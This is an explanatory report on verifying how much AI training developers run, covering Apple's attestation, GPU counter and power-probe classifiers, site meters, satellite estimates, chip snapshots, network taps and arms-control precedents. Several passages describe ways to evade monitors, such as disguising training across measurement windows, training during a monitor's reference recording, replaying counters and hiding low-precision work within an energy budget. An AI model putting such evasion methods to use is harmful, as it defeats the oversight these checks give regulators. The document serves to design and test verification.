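Apple has done more than most companies to let outsiders check its own hardware. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests that are too demanding for Apple's phones and computers. Apple designed the original system's chips, wrote its operating system and issues its certificates. *Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published when the service began in 2024, set a goal that even an attacker who tampered with machines in the supply chain shouldn't be able to target a particular user.

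Apple publishes the software for inspection and lists its measurements in a public log. A user's device sends requests only to machines whose software appears in that log. Apple also checks the hardware before it reaches the data center. Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises* quotes Apple's account of photographing components in high resolution, activating a tamper switch and inspecting each server again at the data center, while an outside observer monitors the process.

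An independent auditor examined how Apple prepares these machines between May 2025 and April 2026. In the report that Apple (2026) released, the auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective. Each machine must pass five checks before Apple issues its certificate, and several people must approve the process. The audit is useful evidence about a company that holds its own keys, because someone outside the company tested how it issues certificates.

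The audit has limits that would matter for AI training. Apple keeps some machines in space it rents from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and the auditor did not examine physical security there. Apple instead reviews those companies' audit reports each year. The auditor also gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

Attestation can miss security flaws even in a system as carefully built as this one. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, a company blog post, describes a flaw that allowed changes to configuration files during startup. Attestation identified the installed software but didn't measure those files. An outside researcher found the flaw in the test environment Apple provides, and Apple fixed it and paid a $150,000 reward.

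In 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centers. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new machines combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. A hyperscaler that trains on its own chips could similarly add another company's security chip to each server, so that it couldn't forge a complete report alone. Someone would still have to stop the hyperscaler from tampering with that chip.

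Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, similar to the list of chips a training verifier would want. The ledger covers only machines that Apple has chosen to include. That is enough to protect users, because their devices send data only to listed machines. A similar list wouldn't stop a developer from training a secret model on unlisted chips, because the training run doesn't need data from users' devices.

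## Measuring workloads and sites: experiments and outside observation

A verifier who can't rely on a chip's signed reports can try to measure what the machines are doing. Training a model draws power in a different pattern from serving users, and a site big enough for a very large run is hard to hide from satellites. How useful a measurement is depends heavily on who controls the sensor.

| Measurement | Who controls it when the developer rents | Who controls it at the developer's own site |
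|---|---|---|
| Chip counters and cluster logs | Cloud company, tenant or both | Developer |
| Traffic between machines | Cloud company | Developer |
| Traffic entering and leaving the site | Cloud company and telecoms carrier | Developer and telecoms carrier |
| Electricity from the grid | Cloud company and utility | Developer and utility |
| Satellite images, permits and chip sales | Outsiders | Outsiders |

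### Counters inside the chips

Workload classification means inferring from technical records what kind of job a machine is running. Early research on it aimed to help computer centers use their machines efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 jobs from an academic cluster. They ran ten families of neural network, in 26 variants, and labeled each job by hand. They trained programs to identify the variant from 60 seconds of GPU readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The best program was right 93% of the time. Heim and colleagues report that later classifiers told the ten families apart with about 95% accuracy.

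That figure is weak evidence of how well verification would work. All the labeled jobs were training jobs, so the programs learned to distinguish one network from another, not training from serving. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and on few types of hardware. They also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them undeclared training runs, with a classifier that mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

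The MIT researchers also had no reason to disguise their jobs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested disguised jobs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, they read nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide. Their classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training in 98.2% of 30-second windows. They then spent five rounds inventing a total of 20 families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round.

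Detection fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, where the attacker had studied the previous classifier and the new one had not seen that trick. One trick placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that it filled less than half of either. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. This result is more relevant to a run on thousands of chips, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

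All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud tenant, who controls only its own programs, from a hardware operator, who could forge the counters. SpaceX can read the counters on the GPUs that Anthropic rents at Colossus if SpaceX controls the software that collects the readings. At its own site, Meta could record the counters while its chips served users and replay the recording during training. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission to the verifier and attested monitoring software. The verifier would then depend again on the security of a chip to which the prover has physical access.

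### A probe on the power cable

An outside sensor avoids the problem of forged counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

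Training stood out mainly because, unlike serving, it includes an optimizer update, the step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, so power draw dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the others, and it caught at least 99% of the traces for three of them. The fourth disguise mixed serving with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and so needs only a short update. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these traces, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip. Developers normally use LoRA to adapt an existing model, so this disguise would be more useful for hiding later training than pretraining.

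*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used the same model of GPU but fitted its monitor only to permitted work. Run continuously for a day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden between periods of serving, with a median delay of three seconds. Some of these episodes lasted only five seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 38,000 chips would produce about 4,300 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause and random errors should not.

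The monitor's known weakness, training during the reference recording, is easy to exploit. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data was enough to hide a run that shared the GPU with serving. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so a test with an ordinary run did not expose the fault. At a rented site, the cloud company could clear the tenant's jobs and run the permitted work itself while the verifier recorded it, whereas at a private site the prover would control the machines during the recording.

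### Meters for a whole site

A single meter on a site's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect training from such a meter's readings. In a large run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results. Power falls by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Serving has no steady rhythm in the paper's model, because requests start and finish at different times.

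Their program can follow the rhythm even if the rhythm drifts. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%, so a monthly bill or an annual energy total would be useless for this purpose.

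Only one of eight disguises, large variations in the amount of work between exchanges, did much to hide training. The best version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the detection program still caught 87% of such runs within a day. A small test model trained this way also needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. If the increase were the same at full scale, disguising a run of 6 × 10^25 operations would raise it to about 1.2 × 10^26, which would put a developer trying to stay below a threshold of 10^26 over the limit.

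This is weaker evidence than the probe experiments because it relies on modeled power traces. Real measurements of whole sites are proprietary. The test of the penalty used an AI model with only 30 million parameters. Some serving, such as large batches of offline work, might also have a regular rhythm and cause false alarms. An operator could also install batteries that flatten the site's power draw, perhaps innocently, to protect the grid. The verifier could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips, but that requires access to the site.

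Finding training is easier than measuring how much took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on A100s, an older Nvidia GPU. It ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. Even when the verifier knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.10 to 2.19. A cheater could do the declared work at the lower cost, let the verifier assume the higher one and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit work at 0.51 picojoules:

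(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations for each declared operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On a real GPU, Kimpson and colleagues hid operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. Their theoretical worst case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. The hidden operations in the test were simple arithmetic, which takes less energy than real AI work, so 41% may overstate how much useful work a cheater could hide.

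Extra checks reduced the worst case to 5.9%. These checks require the verifier to rerun the declared work on its own machines, know the speed at which the monitored chips were running, and assume that any hidden work resembled a real AI model's calculations. Outsiders currently have no way to confirm the speed. 38,000 H100s have a peak capacity of about 2.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the A100 percentages applied to them, the meter could miss 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 41% and 1.7 × 10^25 at 5.9%, both above the EU's threshold.

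Evidence from network traffic is thinner. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to show regular exchanges between machines and little traffic with the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking such measurements from network switches. But the operator controls the switches, so a verifier would need its own taps to avoid relying on them, and a carrier can measure only what enters or leaves the site. Low traffic in a carrier's records could cast doubt on a claim that a busy site was serving millions of users, though an operator could send meaningless traffic to support the claim.

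*NVBleed* (2025) showed that timing on the links between GPUs can reveal which application is running. Its best classifiers scored above 82% on one machine and 96% on another, on a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. The applications were scientific programs and AI models being trained, so the experiment did not test whether this timing can distinguish training from serving.

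### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Analysts can estimate a site's capacity without the developer's permission. Satellite images show when a building went up and how much cooling equipment is beside it. Permits may give the size of generators and electrical connections, and companies often announce a site's planned power. Analysts use this information to estimate the power available to the computers, and then estimate the number of chips from that power.

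Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has figures for Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic. At the end of 2025 the campus had more than 600 megawatts for computing equipment. Its chips are Trainium2s, which Amazon designed, and each needs about 871 watts including its share of the server:

600,000,000 ÷ 871 ≈ 690,000 chips.

Epoch AI rounds its own estimate to 700,000 Trainium2 chips. A Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI rates the campus as equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Its 90% range for computing power per megawatt of Trainium2s runs from 15% below the central figure to 20% above. For this campus, that range is equivalent to 400,000 to 560,000 H100s, not counting any error in the power estimate.

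Such a range can set a maximum on the computing done at a site. Running continuously at peak speed, 560,000 H100s would perform about 8.6 × 10^27 8-bit operations in 90 days. Unless the power estimate was too low, nobody could have trained a model with 10^28 operations there in that time.

As with OpenAI's total, the estimate is too rough to reveal an undeclared run, since a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would need only about 8% of the campus. Images and permits also can't show which model the chips trained, how much of the site it used, or whether the chips were serving users instead. People who infer training compute from a site's capacity will tend to overestimate it, which may help explain why, as Kaplan said, public estimates of Claude's training compute were usually too high.

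Chip sales also limit how many chips a site could hold. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, so the Indiana campus would account for about half of them. However, Amazon also supplies the campus's chips, so the total and the site's records come from the same company. At a site with Nvidia GPUs, the verifier could compare the operator's count with a separate seller's records.

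If the developer rents, its spending can also serve as a check. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their main verification methods. That seems right for measuring a run at a known site. Outside observation is more important for finding an undeclared site, because a meter or probe works only where someone has installed it.

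### One user or many

An estimate of a site's capacity is most informative about a developer when that developer is the only user. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of the Indiana campus, so the campus's maximum is also a limit on what Anthropic could have trained there. It is less sure who uses a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, which has the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s. This uncertainty is a major reason Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's Trainium capacity ranges from 500,000 to 700,000. In an ordinary shared cloud, as at Colossus II, images show only the total capacity for all users.

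Exclusive use of a site helps the verifier, and it doesn't require ownership. Anthropic owns neither Amazon site. Google and Meta own much of what they use, but they also need AI chips for advertising and other business. Epoch AI tries to separate the computing available to their AI laboratories from the rest, but acknowledges that it can't separate them precisely. It must also subtract the chips that Google rents to Anthropic and others. An outsider could therefore know the size of a Google data center well and still know little about how much of it was available to train Google's own models.

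Shared use causes the same difficulty for a power meter. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the program detected training even when the run used only 20% of the site's AI power. At a site that a single developer had declared to be for serving only, that would be strong evidence against the developer. But the rhythm might come from any customer's lawful training run if the site is shared. Even with exclusive use, a developer might have declared some training, and the verifier would then have to work out which rhythm belonged to which run and how large each run was.

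### Sites that generate their own electricity

On-site generation can eliminate utility records, one of the few outside sources of information about a data center that a developer owns. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that data centers plan to build for their own use. Of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had contracted, the report could match only 5.9 to 9.6 to particular sites, so outsiders don't yet know where at least 5.4 gigawatts will be. The report projects about 2.5 gigawatts of on-site gas power for Anthropic, roughly a quarter of the 9.6 gigawatts.

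When a site generates its own power, whoever runs the generators will have the power records instead of a utility, so a developer that runs its own generators controls those records as well as the computers. A site that combines its own generators with a grid connection could be more misleading than one with no grid connection, because the utility's bill would be accurate but cover only part of the power. An analyst who relied on the bill would underestimate what the site could train.

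Some outside evidence would remain. Gas turbines are visible from above and usually need air-pollution permits, and the company that delivers the gas has to measure it for billing. To estimate how much electricity the gas produces, the verifier would need to know the type of generator, because simple turbines and engines are less efficient than modern combined-cycle plants. Better Data Center Project reports that 80% of the on-site capacity planned for Anthropic uses these less efficient types. Fuel deliveries also can't reveal a pattern in power use that repeats once a second. Detecting that would require a meter inside the site, installed with the operator's permission or under a legal power to require it.

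## Verification designs that assume the owner may cheat

A developer that runs its own site can refuse to let a verifier install meters, or tamper with them afterward. Several researchers have designed verification systems for cases where whoever owns and runs the machines may be hiding a training run. These systems use records that the owner can't change later and random checks against those records, rather than relying on an honest cloud company to report the run. Nobody has yet built one in full.

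### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that later researchers have drawn on. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The chip stores a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the model.
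3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching transcript to a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats parts of the training and tests whether the results roughly agree.

The chip company has to write and sign the firmware, the chip owner has to install it, and governments have to track chips from the factory to keep the chip directory complete. An owner who doesn't want inspectors in the building can remove the storage drives and send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

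Inspectors need surprisingly few chips. Suppose the rules limit a model to 10^26 operations, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly continues for another 10^26 over 30 days. At the speed Shavit assumes, 10^15 operations a second, the extra training occupies about 38,600 chips. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those will hold at least one from the extra training. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.386 × 0.95, or 37%, chance of holding evidence, and for n chips

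chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − 0.37)^n.

Five chips give about a 90% chance. If the developer went over the limit by only 10^25 operations, inspectors would need about 62 chips.

The number of samples needed also depends on how many chips the developer might have used. If it could have rented any of ten million chips around the world, inspectors would need about 630 samples to catch the larger violation. A developer that trains only on its own machines is therefore easier to sample than one that rents, unless cloud companies disclose which chips they assigned to the renter. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch any developer's run of around 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

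The transcripts are the weakest part of the design. Other researchers have fooled earlier tests of this kind, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. One defense is for the developer to commit to the order of its training data before training starts, so it can't invent a suitable history afterward. This is difficult with reinforcement learning because the model generates data as it trains.

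Shavit expects that a well-funded owner could defeat a chip's protections, but thinks inspectors would usually find physical damage. Detection is less certain now that researchers have shown that the Battering RAM attack can leave no trace, although they tested it on server processors, not AI chips. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues consider a harder case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers may all be helping one government deceive another. The verifier then loses most of the advantage of a site being rented. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to detect a violation even if the others fail.

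| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each job | Existing chips may be insecure |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between machines | The best positions are inside proprietary equipment |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with repeated samples of the declared work | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
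| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Governments could start soonest on the three layers that depend on people. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, so a secret project on that scale would involve many potential whistleblowers. But a violator could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and it may need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering.

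The technical layers need equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. If today's chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can go onto existing machines, but precise monitoring might require a device for every chip. One device per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

To tap all traffic between individual chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the fastest and most proprietary links in the cluster. Links between servers are easier to reach, but at 100 gigabytes a second, a tap there would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

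Someone then has to analyze the samples without leaking them. Baker and colleagues suggest a trusted cluster, where the verifier supplies and guards the computers while the prover controls the surrounding room and checks everything that leaves it. This doesn't require a neutral party to own the site, because each side guards against the other. For human auditors, they discuss physically isolating volunteers who have seen confidential results, citing a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues.

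### Locating chips and limiting their connections

None of this works on chips the verifier doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers, because small sites are increasingly able to train a model together. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but millions of chips are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them.

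In the simplest method, countries declare their data centers, and inspectors count the chips, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure none leave. The study estimates that this would take less than a year, given the political will. Chips could instead report their own location, with distant servers timing their replies, but that would take two to four years and would fail if the owner extracted a chip's secret key.

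The study also recommends keeping AI chips in fewer places, and says the benefit depends mainly on where the chips are and much less on who owns or uses them. That is a good reason to pay little attention to legal title when counting chips, but the operator still matters because its staff can reach both the chips and the cameras.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they could limit how quickly groups of chips communicate. In the study's example, each group has 128 chips, with fast connections inside the group and slow connections to everything else. The slow connections would carry text to and from users but make it hard for groups to train a model together. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a group would take about 28 hours to send a single one-terabyte update (a trillion parameters at one byte each). Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. Developers could reduce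 the delay with methods that exchange less data, so it is uncertain how much the limit would slow training across groups.

Inspectors could check these limits by examining the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. An integrated developer could set aside a hall for serving users and permanently limit the hall's connections. This would be harder for a cloud company, which would have to keep customers who train models out of the hall, or change the limits between customers and have the hall inspected again each time. The limits might also rule out legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

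### A sealed box around each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a box designed to destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could record what is in the AI chip's memory, restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or stop it from running forbidden work. An international authority could later change the rules the processor enforces without replacing the hardware.

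*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that FlexHEGs for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. Chips with the same protections built in might take three to five years. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in research grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, which is very little for a device that might have to go on millions of chips.

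Whoever installs the boxes needs physical access to every chip, and both sides must trust that nobody has hidden a weakness in the processor or the box. Chip ownership matters more here than in most other designs. The lenders behind Anthropic's Apollo-financed TPUs might refuse to accept a box that could destroy the chips, or to let a regulator switch them off. A developer that bought its chips with its own money could agree without asking anyone else.

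### One request through Cankaya's system

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rival nations to agree on a processor that both trust. The paper proposes that each side rely only on computers it supplied itself. Both sides would inspect the simple optical parts between the computers, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light down two fibers.

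The paper defines the prover as the party that owns and operates the hardware, which in the worst case is a government acting together with all its companies. The verifier may also be hostile and want to steal the prover's models, so the design has to expose cheating without letting the verifier take secrets out of the building.

Take a user's question to a chatbot:

1. **Network tap.** The question enters a group of machines through a network cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, including file transfers, staff logins and other tenants' data.
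2. **Signed hash.** The tap computes a signed hash for each batch of traffic without interpreting the contents. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. **Checks by both sides.** A splitter sends the hashes to the prover as well as the verifier. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. It also re-sends the signal with different timing, which removes any message hidden in the delays, and the verifier's device checks that the hashes are still the same.
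4. **Storage.** The prover keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what each series of hashes represents.
5. **Random challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated room in the prover's data center.
6. **Re-execution.** The prover supplies the original data to at least three small clusters in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hash, then runs the declared model on the same question to see whether it gives the same answer.
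7. **Limited disclosure.** The clusters also check whether the work followed the rules. If they agree, a very short result goes to both sides. When there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier picked.

If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated answer differs or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate, because a software fault could be the cause. Cankaya leaves the procedure for that investigation to negotiators.

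The same steps can expose hidden training. Suppose an operator claims its machines are serving users when they are training a model and sending out the updates disguised as answers. The tap hashes the disguised updates like any other traffic. If the verifier picks one of those hashes, the operator has to produce the data behind it, and the declared model won't generate that data from any genuine question.

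This depends on the clusters reproducing the original answer exactly, which is difficult because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. The prover must therefore record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. A small trusted device gives the machine the question but withholds the expected answer until the machine has finished, so that a machine rigged to cheat cannot copy it.

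### Guards, cameras and hidden signals

All of this fails if the prover can connect a cable that bypasses the tap. Cankaya therefore requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves the data center and every device they touch. Cameras, sensors or guards must also watch the tap's cables and the outside of the building, and detect any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Cankaya allows seals and attestation as extra protection but doesn't rely on them alone.

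Signals can leak through the air or along power lines even when every cable is in order. The paper's target is to keep these leaks below about a kilobit a second, since eliminating them would be much harder. At one kilobit a second, sending a terabyte would take about 250 years, which is too slow for ordinary training across several groups of machines. The isolated room needs a stricter limit because the verifier's own computers handle the prover's models and customer data there, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

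### From one request to a training run

Serving users is easier to monitor than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer questions on its own, so the taps need to cover only the cables at its edge. A large training run exchanges data among thousands of chips, so the monitored area might have to include the entire cluster, or the verifier would need much faster taps on the internal network. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple splitters can work at those speeds.

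A group of machines could also train for a long time without sending anything out. Cankaya suggests occasionally filling the group's memory with random data and asking for randomly chosen pieces back, to confirm that no room is left for a hidden model. This would interrupt work for tens of minutes if the group had only main memory, or for hours if it also had storage drives. Comparing the declared work with the machines' total capacity should also help.

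Random checks favor the verifier if they cover all of the chips' time. In 90 days, 200,000 H100s provide 432 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 operations would use about 83 million of them, or 19%. Fifteen randomly chosen checks would have a 96% chance of including part of that run. For a run of 10^25 operations, the verifier would need about 155 checks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that a check detects hidden training whenever it samples some, and that the verifier samples by machine time. If it sampled by traffic volume instead, a run that rarely sent anything past the tap could escape detection.

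Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The paper sets this target for political reasons and does not base it on a priced design. For 38,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the system would have to cost under $114 million, and ideally under $11.4 million. The paper also aims for deployment in weeks or months.

Some parts of these designs already exist. Companies use network taps for other purposes. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, monitors its Frankfurt network with 60 devices that can tap traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built equipment that removes hidden messages from network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper hosted by Oxford, describes a tap in which processors that don't trust each other check the same hashes. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding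 of a small language model in software.

Nobody has tested these parts together against a determined opponent. The working paper's open questions include how to install the taps securely and even how to power them. Until someone answers these questions, the target of weeks or months looks optimistic.

### Proofs without an isolated room

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. If the computation needed to produce such proofs fell far enough, the prover could answer the verifier's challenges with them, and the verifier's computers would never handle the prover's models or customer data.

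They are still expensive. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Processing those tokens takes about

2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10^13 operations,

which an A100 can do in less than a second, so the proof takes at least 800 times as long as the work. Proving every step of a large training run at that rate would need hundreds of times as much computing as the run itself.

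Proving random samples is more realistic. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 of these proofs a day. If a fleet of 200,000 GPUs passed all of them, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs. These figures are for answering users, and a training step is a larger and different calculation. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest training runs.

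Standard versions of the method also reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret, and use whole-number arithmetic that doesn't exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips. A proof covers only the work the verifier asks about, so the verifier would still need taps, and guards to protect them, to know that the prover had recorded everything.

### The four arrangements compared

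Cankaya assumes one party that owns and operates the hardware. The table applies the same system to all four arrangements.

| | Renting from a cloud company | Leasing a dedicated site | Owning and operating the site | Hyperscaler training its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent installation needs | Cloud company and developer, perhaps a landlord and other customers | Operator and tenant, often the building and chip owners | Developer | Hyperscaler, perhaps a landlord and customers |
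| Whose data the taps copy | The developer's, its users' and possibly other customers' | The developer's and its users' | The developer's and its users' | The hyperscaler's, its users' and possibly cloud customers' |
| Can builders fit the equipment during construction? | In new halls, if the cloud company agrees | Yes, if the parties agree before construction | Yes, at new sites | Yes, in new halls |
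| Sites to cover | Every site where the developer rents suitable machines | Every dedicated site, plus any rented capacity | Every site it owns, plus any rented capacity | Potentially its whole network |

The biggest advantage of integration is that one company controls both the cables and the information needed to interpret them. Baker and colleagues point out that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or somebody shares the keys. In a rented cluster, the cloud company can install a tap, but the developer may have encrypted its traffic with keys the cloud company doesn't have. The developer also holds the model, settings and software that the clusters need to repeat the work, so the two companies would have to cooperate to answer a challenge.

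It is also easier to decide who is at fault at an integrated site, because the developer runs its own machines and has no other company to blame. Suppose Anthropic stops renting Colossus after its 90 days' notice and the verifier then challenges a hash from the previous year. If nobody can produce the data, SpaceX might say that Anthropic deleted it, while Anthropic might say that SpaceX was responsible for storing it. A contract could settle in advance who is responsible.

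In a cloud data center, a tap on a shared cable also copies the traffic of other customers, who may never have agreed to let a foreign government's computers examine it, even in an isolated room. The cloud company could avoid this by giving the developer separate machines and cables, which would make the rented space more like a dedicated site.

The best time to install taps is when a building is new, before anyone has connected the servers. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could visit during construction to check for hidden rooms that could hold extra machines. Several of Anthropic's dedicated sites, including River Bend, are still at this stage. At Colossus, engineers would have to add taps to a cluster that is already in use, and both SpaceX and Anthropic would have to cooperate.

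The number of sites affects the cost of verification and the risk of leaks. Under Cankaya's preferred arrangement, each data center has its own isolated room with at least three clusters, so ten sites would need at least 30 clusters, each with equipment that the prover and the verifier have to guard from each other. Using fewer rooms would mean moving secret data between sites. A developer that trained everything on its own large campus would be cheaper to monitor than Anthropic, which spreads its work over several cloud companies and their many sites. But equipping a cloud company's data centers once could cover several developers.

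Hyperscalers are the hardest case because their chips do so many jobs besides training. A verifier would have to monitor far more machines than Google needs for any one training run. Limiting the connections in halls that only serve users would reduce the number of machines that need full monitoring, but Google could then no longer move training into those halls when user demand was low.

Physical security is harder when the developer owns the data center, because the guards work for the company being verified. The verifier would need its own people or cameras there around the clock, and at a rented site too if a government is directing both the developer and the site's owner. A developer that owns its site can also withdraw its consent more easily, because no other company has agreed to the arrangement, although the verifier would know at once because the hashes would stop arriving.

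## Inspections of government and private plants: the arms-control record

Governments have negotiated over foreign inspectors' access to sensitive plants since the 1960s, and many belonged to private companies with their own secrets. Four sets of negotiations covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and in each one, each government made promises to the others about every plant on its territory. A plant's owner therefore could not avoid a declaration by saying that a landlord or tenant was responsible. The results differed most in how close inspectors could get.

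| Agreement | Plants | Who makes the declaration | How close inspectors get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | State and commercial | The state, from the operator's accounts | Inside, using their own instruments or the operator's |
| INF Treaty, continuous monitoring | One Soviet state plant, one private US plant | The two governments | The gate and the fence |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly private | The state, site by site | Inside, with limits to protect secrets |
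| Biological weapons protocol (never adopted) | State and private | The state | Inside, largely as far as the host allowed |

### The state answers and the operator keeps the accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Under the agency's Statute, a state can ask for safeguards on any of its nuclear activities (quoted in IAEA, 2026). Safeguards agreements are therefore between the agency and governments, and a company that owns a reactor is not a party to them. In June 2025, 191 states had agreements in force (IAEA, 2025).

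*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA routinely inspects nuclear plants. National law requires the operator to measure and record the uranium and plutonium in each part of the plant, and the government reports those records to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and compare the records with what they find. They count containers, weigh some of them, send samples to a laboratory, and leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again next time.

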